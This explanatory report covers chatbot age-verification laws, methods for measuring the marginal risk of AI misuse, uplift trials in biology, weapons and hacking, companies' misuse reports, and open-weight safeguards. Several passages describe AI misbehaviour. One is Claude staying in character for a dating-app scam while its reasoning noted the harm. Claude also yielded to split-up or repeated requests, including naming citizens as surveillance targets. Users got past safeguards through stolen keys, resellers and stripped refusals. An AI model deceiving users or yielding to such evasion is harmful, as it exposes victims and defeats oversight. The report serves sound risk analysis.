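The GUARD Act is the strictest of these. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025, and his original version would have required every chatbot to verify every user's age. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the requirement to AI companions and approved the bill unanimously as bereaved parents watched, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

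If the bill became law, companion services would have to freeze all existing accounts 180 days later. They could reopen an account only after establishing that its owner was an adult, and they would have to check again periodically. The bill accepts an age recorded by a bank, an app store or an operating system if it comes from a verified document, but it does not accept a typed birthday alone. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000. Every kind of chatbot would also have to tell all users at the start of each conversation that it is not human.

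The bill's reach depends on its definition of a companion, which covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or "emotional interaction" and that either shows lasting affection for the user or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures". An app that offers a virtual girlfriend clearly fits. ChatGPT might fit too, if a widower talks to it every night about his late wife. A cautious company might then check every user's age, which the committee's change was supposed to avoid. McQue reports that companies are trying to get state laws written to exempt some of their key products.

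The full Senate had not yet voted on the GUARD Act in late June, when ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) criticised the bill. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. New York's legislature passed its own ban on companion chatbots for minors in June, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In August, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) still listed the New York bill as unsigned by the governor.

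Other members of Congress prefer to let minors use chatbots under supervision. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that on 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved a package that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. The House had passed its own child safety package in June by 267 votes to 117. But Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House left out a duty of care, which senators consider essential and which would legally oblige technology companies to prevent harm to minors.

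California already requires companies to offer a safer version of their chatbots to users they know are minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes the state's law, SB 243, as part of a first generation of laws that mainly made companies disclose that users were talking to AI and respond to suicidal messages, for example with a crisis line number. Companies must also remind known minors to take a break, at least once every three hours. SB 243 has the same weakness as the federal privacy law, because it doesn't make companies find out which users are minors.

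In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when their chatbots detect a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. The company already had age prediction and parental controls, so compliance may cost it less than it costs a smaller competitor.

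Raine was 16 and had been using ChatGPT, which accepts users from the age of 13, so even a perfect age check would have let him in. Knowing his age could have helped only if ChatGPT had then responded differently to what he wrote. SB 1119 tries to regulate those responses.

The April version of a related California bill, California State Assembly's *AB 2023* (2026), let companies either use the age signals that state law requires operating systems to provide or give every user the protections meant for children. The second option avoids individual checks and protects a child who lies about her age, but it also makes adults use a service designed for children.

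In Italy, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, while those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their own data if the company explains it in terms they can understand. Requiring parental consent lets parents judge whether their child is ready, since one 13-year-old may be ready for a chatbot when another is not. But children who can lie about their age can often fake a parent's consent too, so enforcing the rule still requires some way to check both.

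### Privacy, adults' speech and displacement

Age checks create records that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer service. Users had sent many of those photos to appeal decisions about their age. A leak from a companion chatbot service could be worse if it connected people's names to what they had confided to the chatbot.

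To limit this risk, the GUARD Act requires companies to collect as little data as they can, encrypt it in transit, delete it when they no longer need it, and never sell or share it. A company that follows these rules has less data to expose in a breach, although periodic checks mean that it has to keep collecting more. Age signals from a phone would expose less, since the chatbot company would never see the user's identity document. Age prediction needs no document for most users, but it involves analysing everyone's habits, including those of adults who would rather show a licence once.

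Civil liberties groups object that the GUARD Act would also burden adults' speech, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that they find its language too broad. An adult who wants to talk about an illness or an affair may decide not to if it means uploading a passport. Supporters can point to a June 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, but that case concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors. Much of what people say to a companion chatbot is about friendship, work or grief, so the courts might not treat the GUARD Act the same way.

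Age restrictions also have drawbacks for minors. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that AI companions can serve young people as tutors or coaches, and that the GUARD Act cuts parents out of the decision. The Act's text supports the point about parents, because it makes no exception for minors whose parents approve. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms instead of age verification and bans.

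Parental controls also have critics. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to one of the bills in the Senate Commerce package. Oversight works best when parents are attentive and kind. A 16-year-old whose father hits him might stop asking for help if he thought his father would get an alert. But parents can't respond to a suicidal message they never hear about, so a good alert system needs people who can judge when telling the parents would be dangerous.

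Probably the hardest objection to answer is that a teenager whom ChatGPT turns away may switch to a smaller service with weaker safeguards and no age check, or run an open-weight model on a home computer. Many scientists in China got around OpenAI's block, and a determined 15-year-old might get around an age check too. Defenders of age checks can reply that many children use whatever is popular and easy to find, so protections on the biggest services would still reach most of them.

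Minors who are banned from a chatbot may switch to one without age checks, which is a reason to prefer a safer version to a ban. A teenager who can still get help with chemistry from ChatGPT has little reason to look for another app. The reason is much stronger for a teenager who has grown attached to a companion character that a law or the company then removes.

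## How can the effect of access on misuse be measured?

Substitutes complicate any measurement of misuse. Restricting a chatbot achieves little if a teenager who loses access to it opens another. Similarly, if a gang writes phishing emails with ChatGPT, OpenAI can count the emails and close the accounts, but the gang might have written much the same emails with another model or by hand. The count measures misuse of ChatGPT, but to learn how much harm public access causes, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without that access.

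A company that improves its monitoring will find more abuse even if the amount of abuse stays the same, and its count leaves out abuse of open-weight models. Companies' threat reports are therefore better evidence of what criminals attempt than of how much harm a release adds.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the idea as researchers now apply it to AI. The paper is about open-weight models, but its six steps for assessing marginal risk work for any kind of release. The table gives the steps and the paper's answers for two kinds of misuse.

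| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People alter photographs of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already do this |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws | Websites can take down known images |
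| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Beginners can now make images of a specific person, and have done so |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, because models help defenders too | With difficulty, because the models run on an ordinary laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and stronger models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing the models already released |

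Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six was enough by itself to show that open-weight models had made society less safe, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

The column on software flaws has held up poorly. Two years later, Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview to find flaws that cast serious doubt on the assumption about stronger models. Project Glasswing was in effect an attempt to keep the other assumption true.

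Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a hosted model used as the comparison is safe, because users can jailbreak it. They also acknowledged that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risk and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A formula for the extra harm

A simple formula, meant only as a teaching aid, shows how the parts fit together:

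**Extra harm = people who gain access × share who intend harm × rise in their chance of success × damage per success − harm prevented by defenders with the same access**

The rise in the chance of success includes only what the model adds to the best substitute those people already have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people gain access to a model and one in 100,000 is malicious. That gives 100 malicious people. If the model raises each one's chance of success from 1.0% to 1.5%, it adds 0.5 incidents on average. If another available model already gives them a 1.4% chance, the new one adds only 0.1 incidents.

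If each incident does $2 million of damage, the extra damage is $1 million in the first case and $200,000 in the second. Now suppose that defenders with the new model prevent $300,000 of damage that they could not have prevented with no model. Damage caused and damage prevented have to be measured against the same baseline, so subtracting this $300,000 from the $200,000 would not show that the release makes the world safer. The defenders could have used the other model too, so most of the $300,000 may not be due to the release.

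An average can also obscure the people who add the most risk. One skilled attacker whose chance rises from 20% to 30% adds 0.1 expected incidents, as many as all 100 people in the second case. The share of people who intend harm may also change, because people who would never have tried a difficult crime may try an easier one.

Researchers can measure how much a model improves a person's chance of success at a task, but nobody can run an experiment to find out how many of the model's users are malicious.

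### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. The best way to measure it resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign some people to use a model and others to work without one, then compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory.

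From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

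Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seemed to help more with growing human cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

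After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for far more people to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

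The result still surprised the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting for their predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would finish. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, predicted 40%.

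The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. They put the chance at 0.7% if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, and at 0.3% if models gave no such advantage. A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. This smaller increase is reasonable because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some outbreaks would begin with an accident among trained scientists.

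The trial may overstate the effect of access on a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and models that would not block them, which a criminal might lack. But it may also understate the effect. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for advice. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says we do not yet know whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

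### Bad hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and struggle to put into words. People cannot easily learn to recognise healthy cells from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If tacit knowledge was the obstacle, better chatbots might not help novices much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer, then join them in the laboratory. Of the 60 participants who had access to models and requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made the failures look like a lack of manual skill.

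But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded in the practical part, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably higher than the rate the others would have achieved with the right choices. Still, much of the failure happened before the laboratory work began, and the models' bad advice contributed to it.

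Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions better. Better advice in a test does not guarantee more success in a laboratory, but it removes one reason for the earlier failures, so the trial is less reassuring about newer models.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. One result of the trial supports them, since more than half the novices without a model learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners.

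### Trials that found an effect

Models have helped more when people could do the whole task on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

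On three of the four tests that had expert results, novices with models outscored experts without them, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. In one exception, a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that contained the key method, and people without models did about as well as those with them. Model refusals and an error in the instructions make that comparison less reliable, but it suggests that uplift depends on what the group without models has, and that a model adds little for someone who already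 has the right document.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, in which Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

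The researchers had defined a material uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the model no longer crossed the threshold in a second round.

In all four areas, experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level, but in three of them the plans did not improve enough to meet the test's threshold. A model can thus give expert-level instructions without adding much to what people can find elsewhere. The test may be too strict, however, because an attacker who gets substantial help writing a new plan doesn't need the model to be good at revising old ones.

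For the newest trial, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people who were already skilled to attack a test network for eight hours, as a security firm does with a client's permission. They paired the participants mainly by experience and gave one member of each pair a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model.

People with the agent scored an average of 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the protected internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The same agent working alone never got in. The highest individual score, though, went to someone working without the agent.

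This result belongs on both sides of the formula, since a criminal and a hired tester would use the same help. But the formula counts only people who intend harm, so it misses accidental damage. The researchers had told everyone which machines they were allowed to attack, but 15 of the 20 people with the agent went beyond those limits at least once, compared with two of the others. On a real network, some of those actions could have accidentally damaged other people's systems.

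### When every release looks harmless

All four trials compared people who had models with people who had none. This design works well for measuring what language models in general add to a search engine, but it does not measure what a developer's next release would add to the models already on the market. The figure of 0.1 incidents in the example is based on that second comparison.

Small gains can add up across releases, as they can under Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the attackers' chance of success by 0.1 percentage points over the best model before it. Each release adds only 0.1 expected incidents, but together the ten raise the chance of success from 1.0% to 2.0%, which doubles the expected number of incidents.

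If two competing companies are both about to release a model that gives attackers a 1.5% chance, each can excuse its release by saying that holding back would achieve nothing because the other will go ahead. Each is right about its own decision, but they could prevent 0.5 incidents if both held back. Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models has this limitation even if it was accurate.

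A developer could avoid the problem by reporting two figures. One would compare the model with the best available substitute, which helps the developer decide whether withholding that one model would do any good. The other would compare it with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without a language model, to show how much more dangerous the available tools have become. It also matters whether anyone could still withdraw the substitute.

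### Rare disasters and old results

Trials are poor at detecting the rare events that people fear most. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a biological weapon from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That tenfold increase could be catastrophic across millions of users. In a trial that gave 77 novices the model, there would be a 93% chance that none succeeded, and the researchers would then see no difference from the group without it.

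Even the smaller example is out of reach, because researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%. They can partly avoid this problem by measuring progress through the earlier steps, as Hong and colleagues did, but then they have to judge how much completing an extra step matters if the person never finishes.

Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Its results appeared in February 2026, when the models it mainly tested were at least about eight months old, and by December those models were several generations behind.

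Developers can test a new model much faster with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, than with a laboratory trial. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities before the laboratory trial began, but access to o3 and similar models produced no clear gain in the laboratory. Researchers have received $3.4 million to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

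The researcher writing for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. If a trial found a large uplift, the developer of a hosted model could tighten its safeguards after some months of extra risk. The plan does not work for open-weight models, because the results would arrive too late.

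## What does the recorded misuse of public models show?

Trials measure what volunteers can do with a model. Outsiders rely on the companies that host models and the agencies that investigate attacks to learn what criminals and governments have actually done with them. The companies can read an attacker's conversations but often don't learn what happened to the victims, while the agencies see the victims but often can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

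### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample is not random.

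They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Investigators can therefore use the score to decide which accounts deserve attention, but not to predict whether an attack would succeed.

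Of the 832 account holders, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. An invented example shows that it could explain all of it. Suppose the same 2,000 people misuse a model in the same way throughout the year, and 1,000 of them are low-risk. In the first half, investigators catch 200 of the low-risk people and 100 of the others, so 33% of those they catch are medium-risk or higher. In the second half, they again catch 200 low-risk people but have learned to catch 250 of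 the others, so the share rises to 56%.

Some signs point to a real change. In the second half of the year, people asked for less help with phishing and more with exploring a victim's accounts, which suggests that more of them were already inside a network. Better detection of serious attackers could also produce that shift. But the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so the researchers were probably not just seeing more of what each person did. Claude also improved during the year, and the score counts the model's contribution, so someone who made the same request in both halves might have scored higher in the second.

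The researchers also found that people's technical skill was only weakly related to their risk scores. Skill was itself part of the score, so they removed it before measuring the relationship. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that a lack of skill used to keep most would-be attackers from completing a full attack, and that this barrier is weakening. The finding is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because a high score does not mean that the attack worked. Anthropic also judged people's skill from their conversations, and errors in those judgements would weaken the correlation. The firm adds that capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring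 by using other companies' models or open-weight ones, so the sample may leave out many of the most skilled people.

### Seven kinds of harm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a broader account, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic published it on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the case counts do not show how common each kind of misuse is. The table gives one example of each kind, as Anthropic describes it.

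| Harm | Example | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and put personal records online |
| Influence campaigns | An advertising company in France ran about 70 fake news sites in about 20 languages | At least 8,913 articles, with little sign of real readers |
| Surveillance | A consultant built a system for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The system is in use and does not need Claude to run |
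| Conventional weapons | A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software for rockets | A test flight apparently failed |
| Biology | A researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks | Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited |
| Fraud | A studio in China ran dating apps on which AI personas posed as people | At least 25,000 people talked to the personas in two weeks |
| Distillation | Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train its own models | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July |

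Anthropic withheld the names and countries of the people in the biology cases. It says they were working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. The distillation cases need more caution because Anthropic is accusing its competitors. China has rejected similar accusations from the US government.

Few of these people signed up as ordinary customers in a country that Anthropic serves. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, who paid for both. Other groups got access through resellers, or used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. If Anthropic had stopped accepting new customers from the public, it would have hindered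 the Bangladeshi operation but not the activist, who depended on other customers being careless with their keys.

Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but its safeguards worked less well when the hacker split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude also refused at first to write a report for a Chinese security office on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

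Banning an account also doesn't take away what the user has already built. The group in Yemen had made a simulation toolkit that works offline. In May, Anthropic banned a reseller that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, but the operator was back within days. The reseller then changed its service to send biology questions to other companies' models, which refused less often. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the job as fixing a chatbot that refused too many harmless questions.

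### The dating apps

The fraud case shows that an AI company can host a scam for weeks without any single conversation looking wrong. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude ran about three in four of the profiles that users saw. Users who ran out of messages had to buy more. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media when users grew suspicious.

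The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, whose customers know that the character is artificial. The apps deceived their users through statements made outside the conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

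Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. A person who wrote one message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 people working every day to replace it. Fraudsters have long hired people to write such messages, and Claude made this much cheaper. Other models could have done the same. The studio was already using another company's small model to suggest replies to its human workers, and might have given that model the personas as well. The number of messages therefore probably overstates the marginal risk from Claude.

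Anthropic's figures also don't measure the harm. They include the number of people who talked to a persona, but not how many of them paid or how much they lost.

### Who is missing from the counts

The dating studio used at least three companies' models for different jobs, and each company could see only its own part. Companies sometimes fill these gaps by sharing what they know. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, which led Anthropic to an operation that wrote fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. OpenAI has also reported distillation attacks on its models since early 2025, and Google published a report on such attacks in 2026, so Anthropic is not the only target. But each company chooses its own cases and definitions, so adding up their reports would not give a total for the industry.

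None of these counts is given as a share of all users. The 832 accounts Anthropic banned would be about one in 12,000 if it had ten million users, and one in 120,000 if it had 100 million. A company whose user numbers double in a year should expect to ban about twice as many people, even if its users are no more likely to misuse its models than before. To find out whether wider access makes misuse more common, we would need the number of users in each period, an estimate of how much abuse the company misses, and a consistent definition of abuse.

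Even the number of people behind the accounts is uncertain. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh belonged to one person, while one reseller account that Anthropic found in its biology investigation served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### Did the safeguards on Fable work?

All the cases in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one distillation case. Anthropic found no other misuse of Fable or of the restricted Mythos models, and attributes this to its safeguards, at least for hacking. That may be right, but the absence of other cases is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

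Fable 5 came out only in June and was unavailable for almost three weeks after that, so by the end of August the public had been able to use it for about 65 days, less than a quarter of the nine months the report covers. If Anthropic found 40 cases spread evenly over the whole period, about ten would have fallen on days when Fable was available. If a tenth of Claude's misuse normally involved the newest model, there would be a 35% chance that none of those ten cases involved Fable. If half of it did, the chance would be only 0.1%, and the lack of Fable cases would be very informative. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which share is closer to the truth.

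Investigations also take time, so Anthropic may not yet have found some of the misuse from July and August. And because flagged requests to Fable fall back to Opus 4.8, an attacker who started with Fable might appear in the records as an Opus user.

The one exception is better evidence than the lack of other recorded cases. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic's classifiers also stopped the bird flu researcher from using its stronger models for the work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

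In both cases the safeguards protected the strongest model, and the user switched to other models. This made a real difference in the bird flu case, because the weaker models could do little beyond planning and data analysis. It may have only inconvenienced Zhipu, which found another leading model to copy. A safeguard's effect depends on the best model still available to the same person, which may be an older one from the same company.

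Fable may have been distilled more than Anthropic's report describes. The Next Web mentions White House claims that the Chinese developer Moonshot had distilled Fable, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign is mainly about Opus.

Restricting access to Mythos may have helped too. A Russian-speaking group that had stolen keys from an AI company tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. But an unauthorised group did get into Mythos Preview in April, despite the restrictions.

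### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which does not depend on one company's records, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The agency linked the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). These programs let a language model run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. Security testers built them to check their clients' defences.

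A framework needs a model to direct it, and the NCSC said that attackers were getting theirs from "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Neither source requires the attacker to have an ordinary account with the developer. The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. According to the NCSC, then, AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In September, Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own cases.

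On 5 December the FBI warned of largely automated attacks on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure since at least October. Its warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. The technical description names one framework, ARTEX, but no language model, so we can't tell from it whether the attackers used a hosted model or an open-weight one. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

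These warnings are good evidence that attackers now use AI in serious operations, since the agencies have no model to sell, but they are poor evidence of how many attacks there are or how many would have happened without AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that investigators often can't see AI assistance in the data that a victim's systems record. In one case, Sophos could prove that the attacker had used AI only because the attacker had left the framework on a device Sophos could examine. The company thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can directly show. That is plausible, but Sophos also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells protection against such attacks.

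Broader breach statistics are also inconclusive. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study, in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. AI may have helped them find and exploit the flaws, but the figure is a share of all breaches, so it would also rise if attackers used stolen passwords less often.

### Release dates and attack dates

The official record is unclear about when attacks rose, which makes it hard to conclude that the summer's releases caused the autumn attacks. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that this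 was still the case. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in attacks to September.

Perhaps the reports of earlier attacks took weeks to reach the agency. The statements may also describe different things. If criminals who already attacked companies by hand switch to AI, AI-assisted attacks will rise while the total stays the same.

If the rise did begin in September, several possible causes came shortly before it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public from 9 July. ARTEX, a free framework that anyone could download, also came out in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the FBI's warning and the reporting on it, attackers were misusing ARTEX by August. They could have combined it with a model that had been available for months. If so, the framework mattered more than any new model.

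ARTEX also continued to spread after it disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. A count up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet, 90% of which had first appeared after 8 October. Removing the original therefore did not stop people from running copies. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and security testers, and the publicity probably attracted more of both, so the number of attackers can't be determined from this count.

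Claude Fable 5.2 appeared on 9 November, so it cannot have started a rise that began in September. Anthropic's records can't confirm or rule out the other explanations, because its September report covers activity only through August and the study of 832 accounts only through March.

Fable's sudden withdrawal in June is a poor natural experiment compared with Italy's month without ChatGPT. The model had been out for only three days, so few attackers can have come to depend on it, and attackers still had every other model.

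Bans on particular groups would make a better test. Anthropic knows the day it banned each group, and the victims' records may show when the attacks slowed or stopped. If a group's attacks fell sharply after the ban and rose again when it found another model, that would be fairly strong evidence that access mattered. If the attacks continued at the same pace, the group either had a substitute ready or had not needed the model much. Anthropic already shares information about these cases with governments and other companies, so together they may have enough data to run this test.

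## What changes when anyone can download the model?

When Anthropic bans an account, the person behind it has to find another way to get access, but nobody can ban a person from a model that runs on their own computer. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy or what they do with it, and most safeguards depend on knowing at least one of these.

### What is left of the safeguards

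| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can keep records and look for suspicious patterns | The developer sees only the people who use its own service |
| Safety classifiers | The developer can check every request | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them |
| Account bans | The developer can close an account | A private copy has no account to close |
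| Corrections | The developer can fix a fault for all users | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one still works |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep running |
| Trained refusals | Users can get past them only with a jailbreak | Anyone with the weights can remove them |

Releasing a model's weights also makes attacks harder to investigate. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attack is hard to trace to a particular open-weight model because the attacker controls any records of the model's use.

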